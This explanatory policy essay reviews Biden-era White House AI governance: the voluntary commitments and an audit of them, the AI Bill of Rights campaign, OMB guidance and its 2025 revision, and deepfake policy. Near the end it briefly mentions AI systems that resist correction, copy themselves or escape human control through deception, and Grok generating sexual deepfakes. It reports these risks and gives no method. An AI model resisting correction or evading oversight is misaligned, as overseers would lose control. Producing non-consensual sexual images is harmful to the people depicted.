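In her testimony of 14 September, Prabhakar called the commitments "a bridge to regulation", which went slightly further than the official line. Two days earlier, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) had called them a "bridge to government action", a much vaguer phrase. Prabhakar also told the subcommittee that additional legislation "will be necessary".

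So Prabhakar did not disagree with Scharre, or with Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who said that her group and the administration "both agree that voluntary commitments are not enough". She defended getting promises first, because they were quick, and making rules afterwards. In the interview and the written testimony, she did not address the narrower complaints that the companies had no duty to prove what they had done and no duty to hold back a dangerous model. The White House could have asked for both commitments in July 2023 without Congress, although the companies might have refused.

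### Did the companies keep their word?

The most thorough check came two years later, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It broke the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company offered bounties for finding flaws, and answered them for all 16 companies. Two researchers independently scored every company, using only what the company itself had made public by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 answers and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

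The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed that September.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. The abstract gives an average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero, including Meta and Nvidia, but the average elsewhere in the paper is 23%. The difference comes from Palantir, which has a zero in the text and full marks in a chart. The lower figure fits the rest of the discussion better. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws and 35% on red-teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of risk on the White House's list.

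The companies scored far better on labelling, averaging 92%, but that average is inflated because half of them made no models that produce sound or images and received full marks anyway. The other eight still averaged a respectable 84%.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only the pledge on public reports required them to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. It also has a strong commercial motive to guard them, as Fist had pointed out. A zero therefore doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, but it does mean that the public couldn't tell whether it had, which was the critics' complaint.

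The study also cannot show how much the pledges changed what the companies did. Wang and colleagues suspected that the first signers scored well because their business practices already fitted the commitments, and Kloczko had argued something similar. There are a few signs that the pledges had an effect. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices, five days after the announcement. OpenAI and Anthropic later gave the government's AI Safety Institute access to their models for testing. Either step might have happened without the pledges, but the companies had promised to work towards both.

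Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review had already reached similar conclusions in July 2024, when she asked the seven original signers what they had done. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming and watermarks but less on sharing information and public reporting. There appears to be no later audit of all 16 companies against the same eight pledges.

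The commitments were worded so vaguely that it was hard to judge whether companies had kept them. Meta earned the mark for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges be precise, fit each company's business and come with public progress reports. They thought the White House had partly learned this by 2024, when it obtained separate pledges on sexual deepfakes.

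### Reporting without a safety standard

The executive order of October 2023 removed one of the objections to the July pledges. Fortune (2023) contrasted it with the pledges because it legally required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety-test results with the government. But the order did not specify a result that a model had to achieve, so a developer could comply by reporting a serious danger and still release the model. The Center for AI Safety had found the same gap in the pledges.

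The White House had a respectable reason for not writing a detailed standard in 2023. The pledges described the testing of models for safety as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and Prabhakar said much the same about red-teaming. A pass mark based on poor tests could have blocked harmless models and approved dangerous ones. But this uncertainty is a weaker excuse for not asking companies to name, in advance, the findings that would make them delay a release.

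Congress has not passed the missing rules. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. That month, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft Senate bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

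Three stronger proposals had been made by early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with the power to block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest and would require approval before each release, much as the Future of Life Institute had asked in 2023. Hashim and colleagues wrote that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, although Trump's order of June 2026 disclaimed any mandatory licensing. They also reported that the White House's SI Force had given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Morar and Trivedi had asked for independent audits in the week after the pledges came out.

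## Did the White House do enough about harms AI was already causing?

The pledges and the reporting requirement dealt mostly with AI models that companies had yet to release. Civil-rights groups were more worried about older, simpler systems that police, employers, lenders and welfare offices already used. In a letter of 11 October 2023, published by Senator Markey's office (2023), sixteen Democrats in Congress listed some of the damage. That February, police had arrested a Black woman, eight months pregnant, for robbery and carjacking because of a false facial recognition match. It was the sixth known wrongful arrest of a Black person in the United States caused by such an error. Algorithms had also wrongly flagged benefit claimants for fraud, and some lost money they badly needed. Researchers had found that credit scores were less accurate for poor and minority borrowers, and that hiring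 software was biased by gender.

Systems like these were far too small to fall under the reporting requirement. The groups wanted a different kind of rule, and they thought the White House had already written it in the AI Bill of Rights.

### The campaign to make the AI Bill of Rights binding

On 13 June 2023, more than 60 organisations wrote to Prabhakar, OMB director Shalanda Young and Neera Tanden, Biden's domestic policy adviser. In *Next Steps to Advance Equity and Civil Rights in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the organisations praised the AI Bill of Rights as "a landmark document" and asked the officials to make it binding through the guidance that OMB was preparing. Agencies would then have to take the steps it set out for every automated system they built, bought, used or paid for. The groups also wanted the government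 to finish work it had already promised, such as guidance on the algorithms that landlords use to screen tenants.

By August the White House had announced that an executive order was coming. The Center for American Progress (2023), a liberal think tank, and eight other groups wrote to Biden and Harris, with a copy to Prabhakar, saying that OMB guidance alone would not be enough. They wanted the order itself to bind agencies, contractors and grantees, with plans due in 90 days and full compliance within a year. Law enforcement and national security agencies would get no exemption, and local police would have to comply if they bought AI with federal grants. The groups stressed that the government is the country's largest employer and one of its largest buyers of technology, so its terms could influence what companies build.

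Four days later, five groups made a more technical request in Upturn's *Letter to the Biden-Harris Administration on their forthcoming AI Executive Order* (2023). They wanted agencies to push companies to test their systems for discriminatory results and to search for less discriminatory alternatives. Research they cited suggests that such alternatives usually exist. Several models can be equally accurate overall and still treat groups differently, so a company can often choose a fairer one with little or no loss of accuracy. The groups also wanted the Justice Department to run undercover tests of algorithms, much as the government has long used testers to catch landlords who discriminate.

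More than 60 organisations repeated the main demands in September. Axios reported that industry groups thought a binding AI Bill of Rights would be overly burdensome and harm competition. The sixteen Democrats backed the campaign in October, but asked for the principles to cover law enforcement and national security only "wherever possible".

### Objections from business and Republicans

Prabhakar received the opposite complaint two weeks after taking office. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022), the business lobby, wrote to her that OSTP had not consulted openly enough on the AI Bill of Rights and had formally requested public evidence only on biometric technology. The Chamber called the definition of an "automated system" extremely broad. It saw no point in giving outside evaluators, including journalists, full access to a company's system when nobody had agreed on standards for auditing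 AI. It also objected to including data privacy, which it considered a separate subject.

Frank Lucas and James Comer, the Republican chairmen of the House science and oversight committees, sent Prabhakar a letter with 17 questions in January 2023, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Seek Answers on OSTP's AI Bill of Rights*. They argued that NIST had developed its AI framework more rigorously, with workshops and several public drafts, and that OSTP's AI Bill of Rights was sending "conflicting messages". A committee spokeswoman said their main worry was the definitions, which FedScoop's *GOP House committee leaders probe 'conflicting definitions' in NIST AI framework* compares. NIST's definition covers machine-based systems that produce outputs such as predictions or decisions for goals set by people. OSTP's covers any system, software or process that uses computation to make or aid decisions,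 or to collect data. Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services agreed that the two were inconsistent, but she was not sure this mattered much as long as neither document was binding.

Prabhakar replied that "these documents are not contradictory" in a letter that FedScoop's *White House science adviser defends 'conflicting' AI frameworks released by Biden admin* made public that summer. She wrote that the AI Bill of Rights "does not adopt a definition of AI" and deals with the broader set of "automated systems". She added that, under both documents, outside evaluation should respect intellectual property.

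Her reply answers the charge of contradiction. Two documents can cover different things without conflicting, and losing a benefit because of a crude formula is just as harmful whether or not the formula is AI. But her reply doesn't answer the Chamber's complaint that the category was too broad, since she confirmed that it was broad. A better answer to that complaint is that the AI Bill of Rights applied only to systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to important services, as Friedler and Selbst explain. That limit excludes most ordinary software.

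The critics had a stronger case about consultation. Nelson's team had met many people, but publishing a draft would have let anyone point out mistakes. This mattered little while nobody had to follow the paper, but it mattered more once campaigners wanted to make it binding. OMB later dealt with much of this objection by publishing its own guidance in draft and inviting comments.

### What Prabhakar told Congress

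Nick Langworthy, a New York Republican, raised the supposed conflict with Prabhakar at a hearing on 14 September 2023. In the transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *How Are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), she called the AI Bill of Rights "part one", which covered values, and the NIST framework "part two", which covered the processes an organisation needs. She described using the framework as "table stakes", because it only listed the questions to ask, and said nobody quite knew yet how to make AI systems safe and effective.

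This account made the two documents sound more alike than they were. NIST says its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so an organisation willing to accept a lot of risk can follow it and do very little. The AI Bill of Rights names particular harms people should be protected from. Friedler and Selbst consider this the key difference, and it matters far more than the definitions Lucas and Comer had asked about. The civil-rights groups had also told Biden in August that following the NIST framework was no substitute for following the AI Bill of Rights.

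Nancy Mace, who chaired the hearing, complained that OMB was more than two years late in giving agencies guidance on AI, which a December 2020 law required it to do in coordination with OSTP. She asked why the process had stalled. Prabhakar said OMB was working on it "in a very focused manner".

"Two years late," said Mace.

"We will get there," Prabhakar replied.

Prabhakar did not explain the delay or say when the rules would be ready. OMB was mainly responsible, and the delay had begun before she took office, but Mace was right to press her because agencies were adopting AI without the rules Congress had ordered. OMB published a draft seven weeks later.

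Mace and Langworthy also asked about the public lists of AI uses that an order from Trump's first term required agencies to keep. A Stanford white paper had found that many agencies had posted no list, and Mace said the Department of Homeland Security had left out an important facial recognition programme. Prabhakar called the lists "very much work in progress". When Langworthy asked her to pledge to make them complete and accurate, she agreed that the public should know how agencies use AI and said the government was making progress. The gaps mattered to the civil-rights groups because people can hardly challenge a system they don't know about.

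Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican with a background in law enforcement, came closest to the groups' concern. He said he was "strongly against" the government using AI to enforce laws, and he read back Prabhakar's written warning that AI could erode privacy as surveillance increases. But he asked her about hackers, and she answered about cyberattacks, so she never had to say what limits she would put on police use of AI. Eric Hysen, the department's chief information officer, assured Higgins that officers, not software, make the final decisions. That safeguard does little if officers believe the software, as they did when they arrested the pregnant woman.

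### What the campaigners got

Biden's order required OMB to set minimum practices for any government AI that affects people's rights or safety, and to draw on the AI Bill of Rights and the NIST framework "where appropriate". Friedler and Selbst compared the texts and found that OMB had relied heavily on the AI Bill of Rights and had reused some of its sentences almost unchanged.

| What the groups asked for | What the order and the OMB guidance did |
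|---|---|
| Agencies must follow the AI Bill of Rights | Made many of its practices compulsory, but did little on privacy |
| Agencies must stop using systems that fall short | Required this from 1 December 2024, unless an agency granted a waiver |
| Contractors must comply | Covered AI that they built or ran for an agency |
| Grantees must comply | Did not mention grants in the guidance's statement of its scope |
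| No exemptions for law enforcement or national security | Covered many police uses, with exceptions and waivers, and left out national security systems |
| Full compliance within a year of the order | Set a deadline 13 months after the order |

For example, an agency that wanted software to help decide who gets a benefit first had to weigh the expected gains against the risks, test the software in conditions close to real use, and get an independent review. After the software went live, the agency had to keep checking it for errors and discrimination. If the software contributed to a refusal, the agency had to tell the person and, where practicable, offer an appeal to a human. OMB said that no system was too simple to count, so the guidance also covered models such as the Department of Veterans Affairs' use of logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate its patients'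 health risks.

The weak point was that each agency's chief AI officer could waive some or all of the practices for a system. In its comments on the draft, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2023) asked OMB to make waivers public, set end dates for them and allow challenges. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, called the final version, released in March 2024, "an important step, but only a step". It liked the broad list of uses that OMB presumed to affect people's rights, but said that exceptions and waivers for national security and law enforcement "significantly undercut" the protections.

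The groups also had good reason to care about grants, because most of the harms in the October letter happened outside the federal government, in local police forces, banks and employers. The Leadership Conference noted that states and local authorities also make most decisions about public benefits. Conditions on federal money were the groups' main way of reaching these state and local bodies without a new law. So the campaign won most of what it wanted on how federal agencies use AI, but far less on AI use outside the federal government, where most of the people in its examples had been hurt.

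### What survived after January 2025

Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump gave OMB 60 days to revise the guidance. In a letter of 6 March, the ACLU (2025) and twelve other groups asked Russell Vought, the new OMB director, to keep the minimum practices and the public lists of AI uses. They used arguments that Trump might accept, saying that he had created the lists himself in 2020, that Congress had since written them into law, and that testing would stop agencies from wasting taxpayers' money on AI that did not work. The groups called the guidance "a functional, effective compromise", though the ACLU had found it too weak a year earlier.

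They got much of what they asked for. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), which replaced the earlier guidance, Vought (2025) promised "strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy". Friedler and Selbst found that the new memo kept the definition of AI, the chief AI officers, the public lists and most of the minimum practices, including testing, monitoring and appeals. Agencies still had to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply. Friedler had worked on the earlier guidance and might be inclined to overestimate its influence, but the comparison rests on quotations from both texts.

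Vought removed two of the protections that mattered most to individuals. Agencies no longer had to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision, or let people opt out of such decisions. Ending the notice requirement also weakens the right of appeal, because people who don't know that software was involved may see no reason to ask for human review. Vought also removed explicit discussion of equity, and took election systems and many uses in education off the list of AI that OMB presumed to be high-impact.

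Goodman (2025), in *Accelerating AI in the US Government*, took a more negative view of a companion memo on buying AI, writing that it "all but erases" Biden's version, including the testing requirements. This overstates the change to testing, since the new memo tells agencies to make their contracts comply with the minimum practices in M-25-21. Goodman agrees with Friedler and Selbst on bias and equity.

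It is harder to tell how far agencies follow the new rules. Vought classed AI used for immigration and asylum decisions as high-impact, but civil-rights advocates told Axios (*DHS crashes into Trump's AI in government roadmap*, 2025) that the administration was not protecting privacy in practice. Olga Akselrod, an ACLU lawyer, called Biden's safeguards "modest" and said rolling them back was "a grave mistake".

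### Prabhakar on present and future harms

At the Fortune conference in July 2023, Prabhakar said she did not want to live in a world full of biological threats because of AI, and "equally" did not want one where police arrest an innocent Black man because software cannot recognise Black faces properly. "Neither of those is acceptable," she said. In written testimony that September, she noted that AI had already led to less accurate medical diagnoses for Black people and higher mortgage rates for Hispanic people. She later told Hendrix that some employers were using AI to watch their workers in ways that "dehumanize jobs".

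The administration's policy treated her two examples less equally. Biden compelled companies to provide information on whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. None of the main measures put a comparable duty on the local police forces that make most arrests, or on the companies that sell them facial recognition.

Her testimony also didn't mention that people could lose control of an AI system, a danger that concerns many safety researchers. The closest of her four categories of risk was safety and security, where she mentioned car crashes and battlefield errors, in which a machine fails, and cyberattacks and biological threats, in which a person misuses one. A highly capable system that pursues its own goals and resists correction fits neither description. But the White House had not ignored this danger. The July pledges included tests for models that copy themselves,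 and the October order listed escaping human control through deception among the dangers of powerful models. The omission seems to be more in how Prabhakar described the risks to Congress than in the policy itself.

By the spring of 2024, Prabhakar thought the first large-scale harm of generative AI was sexual deepfakes, AI-made images that show real people naked or in sexual situations without their consent. Most victims were women and girls. She told the Associated Press that she turned to companies first because that was the fastest response possible (O'Brien and Ortutay, *The White House is pleading with Big Tech to shut off the ...*, 2024).

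In *A Call to Action to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, Prabhakar and Klein (2024) asked payment firms to cut off websites that make their money from image-based sexual abuse. They also asked cloud providers and app stores to act against apps marketed for making abusive images, and platforms to help victims get images taken down. Jennifer Klein, who directed the White House Gender Policy Council, told the Associated Press that voluntary action did not change "the underlying need for Congress to take action", and Prabhakar agreed.

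Congress passed the Take It Down Act after Biden and Prabhakar had left the White House, and Trump signed it in May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. Breeze Liu, a survivor of this kind of abuse, campaigned for the law. She discusses its use against deepfakes in Masters of Scale's *How to use AI to fight online image abuse*.

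The abuse was still happening in late 2025, when users of the social network X had its built-in chatbot, Grok, make sexual deepfakes of young women, often directly under the women's own posts, according to *Deepfakes are dooming us*, an article in the campaigning magazine shado. Most of the 2024 call to action would not have applied, because it was aimed at websites and apps that specialised in such images, and Grok is a general-purpose chatbot on a major platform. The only relevant request was that app stores make all developers prevent non-consensual images, and that too was voluntary.
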